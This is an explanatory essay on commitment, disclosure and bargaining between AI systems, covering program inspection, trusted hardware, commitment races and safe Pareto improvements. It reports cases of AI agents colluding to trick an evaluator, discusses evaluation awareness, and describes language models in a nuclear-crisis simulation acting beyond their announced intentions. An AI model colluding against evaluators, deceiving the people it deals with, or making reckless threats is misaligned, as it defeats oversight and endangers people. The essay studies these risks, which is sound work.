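In the proof, each player submits a commitment device, an abstract version of a program that can read the other player's program. Whether the device discloses its owner's type and how it acts both depend on the other player's device. If the two devices are the agreed pair, they disclose their owners' types and carry out the deal. If a player submits any other device, the opponent's device discloses nothing and punishes that player.

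The punishment works only if the player who deviates doesn't learn its opponent's type. A strong side expects 0.60 from war against an unknown opponent, but 0.75 if it knows the opponent is weak. If the devices disclosed their owners' types to everyone, a strong side could learn its opponent's type and then attack if the opponent was weak.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Each player can prove its exact type, and nobody can fake a different one.
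- The devices are binding, and each can respond to the other.
- The players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is.
- They can all see a random signal that none of them can manipulate.

The players must also choose the same deal from the many that the theorem allows. DiGiovanni and Clifton called the result an idealised standard and wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and commitment ability it requires.

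They also designed a program that serves the same purpose as these devices without requiring an exact match. It simulates the other program, then discloses and cooperates if the other would do the same. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each also has a small probability ε of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally. A shared random signal makes both programs do this at the same moment, which ends the chain of simulations.

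This makes the program slightly exploitable. A player who deviates can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it if ε is 1%.

A party that could prove its strength while hiding its weak point would not need a promise before disclosing. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022) shows this in the two-country example, but warns that selective disclosure may be hard for AI systems. If a neural network has no clean division between its strategy and its secrets, revealing its strategy also reveals its secrets.

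### Checking that the code is real

Clifton and colleagues suggest that AI systems could copy themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until satisfied. But the counterpart would need to know that the copy was faithful and that the same code controlled the original. An owner could hand over a peaceful copy and run a different version on the machines that control its weapons.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle and suggest two designs. A system could keep its strategy and private information in separate modules and expose only the strategy. Or both parties could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what their commitment devices allow. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents.

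These designs protect secrets by limiting what an inspector learns, but they can't show that the program inside the box is the one that will act outside it. More capable AI systems might find a way to prove this, but they might also find better ways to fake it.

Trusted hardware comes closer to a solution. Schlegel and Sun describe chips that can certify to an outsider which code they are running while keeping the data secret. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, this protection reduces performance by no more than about 7%, so it is practical for large AI models. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by exploiting the timing and pattern of its memory use. A certificate also covers only the chip that issues it, and the owner may have others. In the strong/weak example, a side's strength could depend on weapons and computing power that its code would not reveal.

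Even a faithful copy is useful only if inspecting it shows how the system will behave later. The 2025 evidence is fairly encouraging for simple programs, since the best language model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment could usually tell from the code whether a program would cooperate. But those programs were readable, and a large neural network is much harder to interpret. The same work also found deceptive as well as cooperative behaviour, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* draws on it to call for practical safeguards wherever commitments depend on inspecting programs.

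If inspectors can't interpret a network's weights, they have to test its behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a system can behave differently on any input outside the test set without the inspector noticing. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise a test, is a problem because tests deter cheating only if the system can't tell them from the real situation. Duclaux and colleagues also cite 2026 reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. These reports are good evidence that AI agents sometimes try to defeat an inspection, though they don't show how often agents would succeed against a careful inspection.

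An inspection can keep the peace without being perfect. Suppose honest strong sides always pass as strong, and a weak side that fakes its results passes with probability f. If it passes, it expects 0.65. If it fails, its opponent knows it is weak and settles on the usual terms, which give the weak side 0.35. It would get the same by being honest, so it loses nothing by faking.

If each side has bound itself to fight any opponent it catches faking, the weak side expects 0.65f + 0.30(1 − f) from faking. This is more than 0.35 if f is above 1/7, so inspectors would have to catch at least six out of seven fakes to deter faking. The threat has to be binding because a side that catches a weak opponent would rather settle than fight. Less reliable disclosure therefore depends more on commitment.

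Independent developers could unintentionally make inspection harder. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated on this beforehand.

### When more information does harm

Unravelling keeps the peace in the strong/weak example, but it can also expose a weak party to an attack that ignorance would have prevented. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show this with a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker that doesn't know which. Their payoffs depend on the defender's type and on what the attacker does:

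| The attacker chooses | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| a major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| a minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| to hold back | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from holding back. So it launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whatever its type.

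Now an AI system advises the defender. It knows the defender's type, acts in its interest and can publish proof of its type. If the defender is strong, the AI system publishes the proof, the attacker holds back and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the AI system publishes nothing, but the attacker infers the weakness from the silence and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though its adviser is competent and loyal.

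The defender would be better off if the AI system could commit to silence before learning the defender's type. Without that commitment, the attacker knows that the AI system would disclose a strong defender's strength, so it treats silence as a sign of weakness. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) states the general principle that a party that can commit in advance to a disclosure rule does at least as well as in any equilibrium where it decides later what to show. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties that don't want to reveal everything, because the other side would use the information to leave them with the bare minimum. In some equilibria, such a party is worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

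Private information from an adviser can also hurt the party that receives it. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true, or decline to guess. It loses 10 if it guesses wrong, so without help it declines, the attacker chooses its milder move and the defender gets 3. If an AI system privately tells the defender the answer, the defender will guess correctly. The attacker expects this and switches to its harsher move, so the defender gets 2.

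Disclosure harms the weak defender but not the weak side in the strong/weak example, because only the latter can bargain. Once its weakness is known, the weak side accepts 0.2 from a strong opponent, which is better than the 0.15 it would get from war. In Mattsson and colleagues' model, the attacker only chooses how hard to strike. Against a weak defender, it gains only 1 by launching a major attack instead of a minor one, while the defender loses 12. If the two could make payments, the defender could offer a little over 1 for a minor attack and both would gain, provided the attacker could commit to the deal.

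## How the ability to commit can itself cause conflict

An attacker that can commit to a mild attack if it is paid can also commit to a harsh one if it isn't. Anything that makes a promise believable, such as a bond, sealed hardware or readable code, also makes a threat or a stubborn demand believable. Better ways to commit could therefore cause some wars between AI systems as well as prevent others.

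### Bargaining power from tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling described this side of commitment in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), decades before Fearon wrote. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, the house would cost him more than $21,000 including the forfeit, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows this can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

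The bet is a bond, like the one that could make the loser of a lottery keep its promise. But the buyer posts this bond without the seller's consent, and it gives him a larger share of the gains from the sale without adding to them.

Threats work the same way. In the first example of a bargaining range, two equal sides dispute a good worth 1, and each expects 0.4 from war. Suppose side 1 says it will fight unless it gets 0.6. If side 2 offers 0.5, side 1 would rather take it than fight, so the threat isn't credible. But if side 1 has bound itself to fight, side 2 loses nothing by giving in, because it keeps 0.4, the same as it expects from war.

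A side that can bind itself can also threaten something much worse than war. If side 1 could commit to destroying the whole good unless side 2 gave it up, side 2 would have to accept any share it was offered, however small. Without the commitment, the threat would not be credible, because side 1 would have no reason to destroy something it wants.

Schelling also described how the ability to commit can prevent agreement. He imagined a society where "cross my heart" is absolutely binding, so whoever makes a firm offer first wins. But if people bargain by letter and an offer binds its sender on signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then "both are bound to incompatible positions".

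### Two demands for 60%

Suppose both sides in the bargaining-range example commit to demanding 0.6 of the good before either learns what the other has done. Their demands add up to 1.2, so they fight and get 0.4 each. Neither side is hiding its strength or its costs, power isn't shifting, and the good is easy to divide.

This table shows what one side gets, assuming that two flexible sides split the good evenly and that a flexible side gives in to a bound one:

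| | The other side stays flexible | The other side binds itself to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Bind itself to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A side that binds itself never does worse than one that stays flexible, and it does better if the other side is flexible.

In the economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of such clashes, both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and talks can fail if both would lose a lot. Hidden information therefore still has a role. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, report that when these losses are known and certain, commitment typically changes only who gets what.

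Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that conflict can occur without hidden costs if attempts to commit sometimes fail. Suppose each attempt in the 60% example succeeds with probability 0.8. If the other side's attempt succeeds, a side gets 0.4 whether or not it tried to commit. If the other side's attempt fails, a side gets 0.6 if it has committed and 0.5 if it hasn't. So both sides try, and with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 both succeed and they fight. Each side's expected payoff is about 0.44, less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split.

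More reliable commitment makes war more likely. If each side's attempt to bind itself succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of war is 81%. If attempts never fail but slightly reduce the payoff of the side that makes them, there are three possible outcomes: side 1 binds itself and side 2 gives in, side 2 binds itself and side 1 gives in, or each side chooses at random whether to bind itself. In the third outcome, if an attempt reduces a side's payoff by 0.01, each side binds itself 90% of the time, so the chance of war is again 81%.

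The result depends on timing. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, clashing attempts to commit may be unavoidable if the sides can make them only before negotiating and the attempts can fail. In a later model from *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random, and the two sides then hold out against each other in a war of attrition.

People may be less stubborn than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students divide 12 euros with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. One student proposed a division, and if the other refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Theory predicted that responders who could bind themselves beforehand to a minimum share would insist on 10 euros. They asked for about 6.4 on average. When proposers could bind themselves too, demands clustered more tightly around an equal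 split. In late rounds, pairs who could commit lost almost nothing, while pairs who could not were still losing money to refusals.

This is good evidence that the power to commit need not cause conflict when an obvious fair division exists. Six euros each is about as obvious as a division can be, but parties that value the disputed good differently may have no obvious fair division.

### Is this a commitment problem?

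The narrow definition requires a deal that some party would break. The even split doesn't qualify, because a side without the power to bind itself would have no reason to give up 0.5 for a war worth 0.4. But an agreement that neither side will bind itself does qualify, because either side would break it to get 0.6 instead of 0.5.

Under the broad definition, whether such a conflict counts as a commitment problem depends on how reliable the commitments are. If attempts to commit can fail, the only equilibrium leaves both sides worse off than an even split, so the conflict is a commitment problem. If attempts are certain to succeed, there is an equilibrium in which one side binds itself and the other gives in. That outcome wastes nothing, so a war would be a coordination failure. Clifton and colleagues classify incompatible commitments this way.

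A supporter of the unification thesis can thus count many of these wars as commitment problems, because the parties could not commit to not committing. But this undermines the practical argument for building commitment devices, since the two sides in the 60% example would have had peace if neither had been able to bind itself at all.

### The race to commit first

If each side could see the other's commitment as soon as it was made, the slower side would give in and there would be no war. But each side would then want to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that this incentive could push AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought carefully.

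Agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will themselves give in to a credible threat. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, meaning before it works out what its opponent has committed to, whatever the order in clock time. An AI system might work out its opponent's commitment by reasoning, and it would then have good reason to yield. If it commits before doing that reasoning, the opponent may have to yield instead. Schelling made a similar point about a negotiator who can't receive messages and so can't be deterred by the other side's commitment.

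Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each decide early on to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war.

Two systems can end up fighting because they have committed to different rules for dividing a resource, even if both rules are reasonable. Suppose they are dividing one unit of computing power, system 2 has no use for more than 0.6 of it, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each 0.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 0.625 for system 1 and 0.375 for system 2. If system 1 has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and system 2 to the Nash solution, they demand 0.625 and 0.5. These demands exceed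 the available computing power by 0.125, so the systems fight.

Committing early prevented war in the strong/weak example, but both sides signed the same agreement. Before learning its strength, each side expects 0.45 from war, so either could try to hold the other to a worse deal by committing to demand 0.55. If both do this separately, they fight regardless of their strengths, whereas the best contract signed after they learned their strengths would have kept the chance of war to 62.5%. Committing before anyone knows who is strong helps only if each side knows what the other is committing to.

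Kokotajlo argues that even AI systems capable of seeing the danger may commit before they are wise enough to do it well, because each gains by committing sooner, although all would gain if everyone waited and learned more. He also responds to the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats, saying that an AI system could make such a commitment just by altering its code and might care less about its reputation. He describes his claims as "weakly held", and the post has no model or data showing how strong the pressure to commit early would be.

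The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system (ASI) could avoid its opponent's influence by committing before it simulated that opponent. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the solution might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

### Conditions and consent

A side could make its demand conditional, for example by asking for 0.6 but settling for 0.4 if the other side is already committed. But DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an opponent who can foresee the retreat will exploit it by demanding more. Each side may therefore still prefer an unconditional demand.

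A better condition is to accept an even split if the other side's program would do the same, and otherwise to fight. The commitment folk theorem relies on conditions of this general kind. Fighting a side committed to demanding 0.6 yields 0.4, the same as giving in. But the programs must be able to read each other before either side locks in a demand, and a race to commit first discourages waiting for that.

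Joint commitments take effect only when both sides consent, so they can't clash with each other. Conflict can arise when one side binds itself alone before talks start. Trusted hardware could help if it enforced only commitments that both sides had approved, though a side might still own other hardware that it could use to bind itself alone.

Consent is harder to get from a large group. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists when every party must agree. Under any majority or supermajority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a party that has committed itself to an excessive demand. But leaving a party out does little to prevent war if that party can start one.

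### Refusing to reward threats

If a side never gives in to threats, an opponent who knows this has no reason to make them. Schelling therefore advised potential victims to commit to refusing before a threat is made. But a victim that refuses every demand it considers excessive will fight often if the two sides disagree about what is fair.

A milder policy is to accept excessive demands only some of the time. In the 60% example, suppose side 2 accepts a demand for 0.6 with probability 0.49 and otherwise fights. Side 1 then expects 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.498, slightly less than from an even split. Side 2 can accept a demand for 0.51 about 90% of the time without making the demand profitable, so small disagreements about fairness seldom lead to war.

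This policy also needs a binding commitment. When side 2 faces a demand for 0.55, it would get 0.45 by accepting and only 0.4 by fighting, so it will be tempted to accept every time. The policy also deters only opponents who know about it when they choose their demands. If side 1 has bound itself to 0.6 because it expected side 2 to give in, the two sides will fight about half the time.

### Safe Pareto improvements

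In a 2022 paper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage even when demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with and even if they disagree about what is fair.

DiGiovanni's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives simulated war as an example. In the 60% case, both sides would still demand 0.6, but if their demands clashed, they would simulate the war and honour the result. Each would have an even chance of getting the whole good, and nothing would be destroyed, so each would expect 0.5 instead of 0.4. If their demands didn't clash, nothing would change.

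This is Powell's costless lottery held after talks fail, so it also works only if the loser is bound to accept the result.

Making conflict less harmful may also encourage harder demands. If side 1 has demanded 0.6, side 2 gets 0.4 by giving in but can now expect 0.5 by demanding 0.6 as well. Parties that foresee this may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni proposes a safeguard called participation independence, which requires each party to make the same demands as it would if the other had refused to take part. To check this, a party has to know what the other's program would have done in a situation that never arose.

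In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found conditions under which each party would choose to take part in an improvement that leaves no party worse off than if it had given in completely. Suppose two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. System A demands a 50% share, while system B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. A would get 20% by giving in and B would get 50%, so the improvement guarantees each at least the equivalent of that share. Neither has to offer the other more than the other would have got by giving in, so neither is rewarded for holding out.

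The guarantee is valuable when war would be much worse than surrender. It has no value in the 60% example, because surrendering and fighting both yield a payoff of 0.4.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement uses a surrogate goal. A developer might train a system that protects people to also protect a worthless token, and to respond to threats against the token as it would to threats against the people. If the token is slightly easier to threaten, an opponent will threaten it instead, and carrying out the threat will harm nobody.

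Several problems remain:

- The parties may insist on different improvements, such as simulations that use different odds, which recreates the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni credits Macé and colleagues with a partial solution under certain assumptions.
- A party must believe that opponents who refuse to take part won't bargain harder against those who do.
- Finding an improvement can be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, found efficient algorithms for some cases, but proved that in others even deciding whether one exists is computationally hard.
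- Surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

The last problem is again the pressure to act early. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule out such improvements by making hasty commitments.

### Threats and bluff in simulated nuclear crises

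*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems may miss mutual gains because they can't make credible commitments, but it also lists extortion and mistaken commitments as risks of being able to commit. It suggests research on mutual transparency, which would make commitments easier to believe, and on limits to the power to commit. These aims conflict unless developers can restrict threats and rash demands without also weakening promises.

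*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence of how language models handle threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. The models reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of their games, depending on the model.

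The models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of low-level actions, but went further than announced in 60% to 70% of more serious ones. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against the other models, usually after showing restraint, but won 75% of its games under deadlines. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear strike while its opponent was still predicting restraint, so its reputation had not committed it to restraint.

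Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The rules may partly explain this, since territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated more.

Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which two sides that believe each other's threats escalate faster. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as credible, and the game ended in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, and their game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, so the evidence for the trap is weak.

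The 21 games are too few for precise estimates, and newer models have since replaced the three that played. More importantly, the announcements weren't binding, so the games tested bluff and reputation, not commitment devices. DiGiovanni has suggested using this simulation, among others, to test whether models make rash commitments. To test for a commitment race, researchers would need to let the models lock in their demands and delay telling each side what the other had done.
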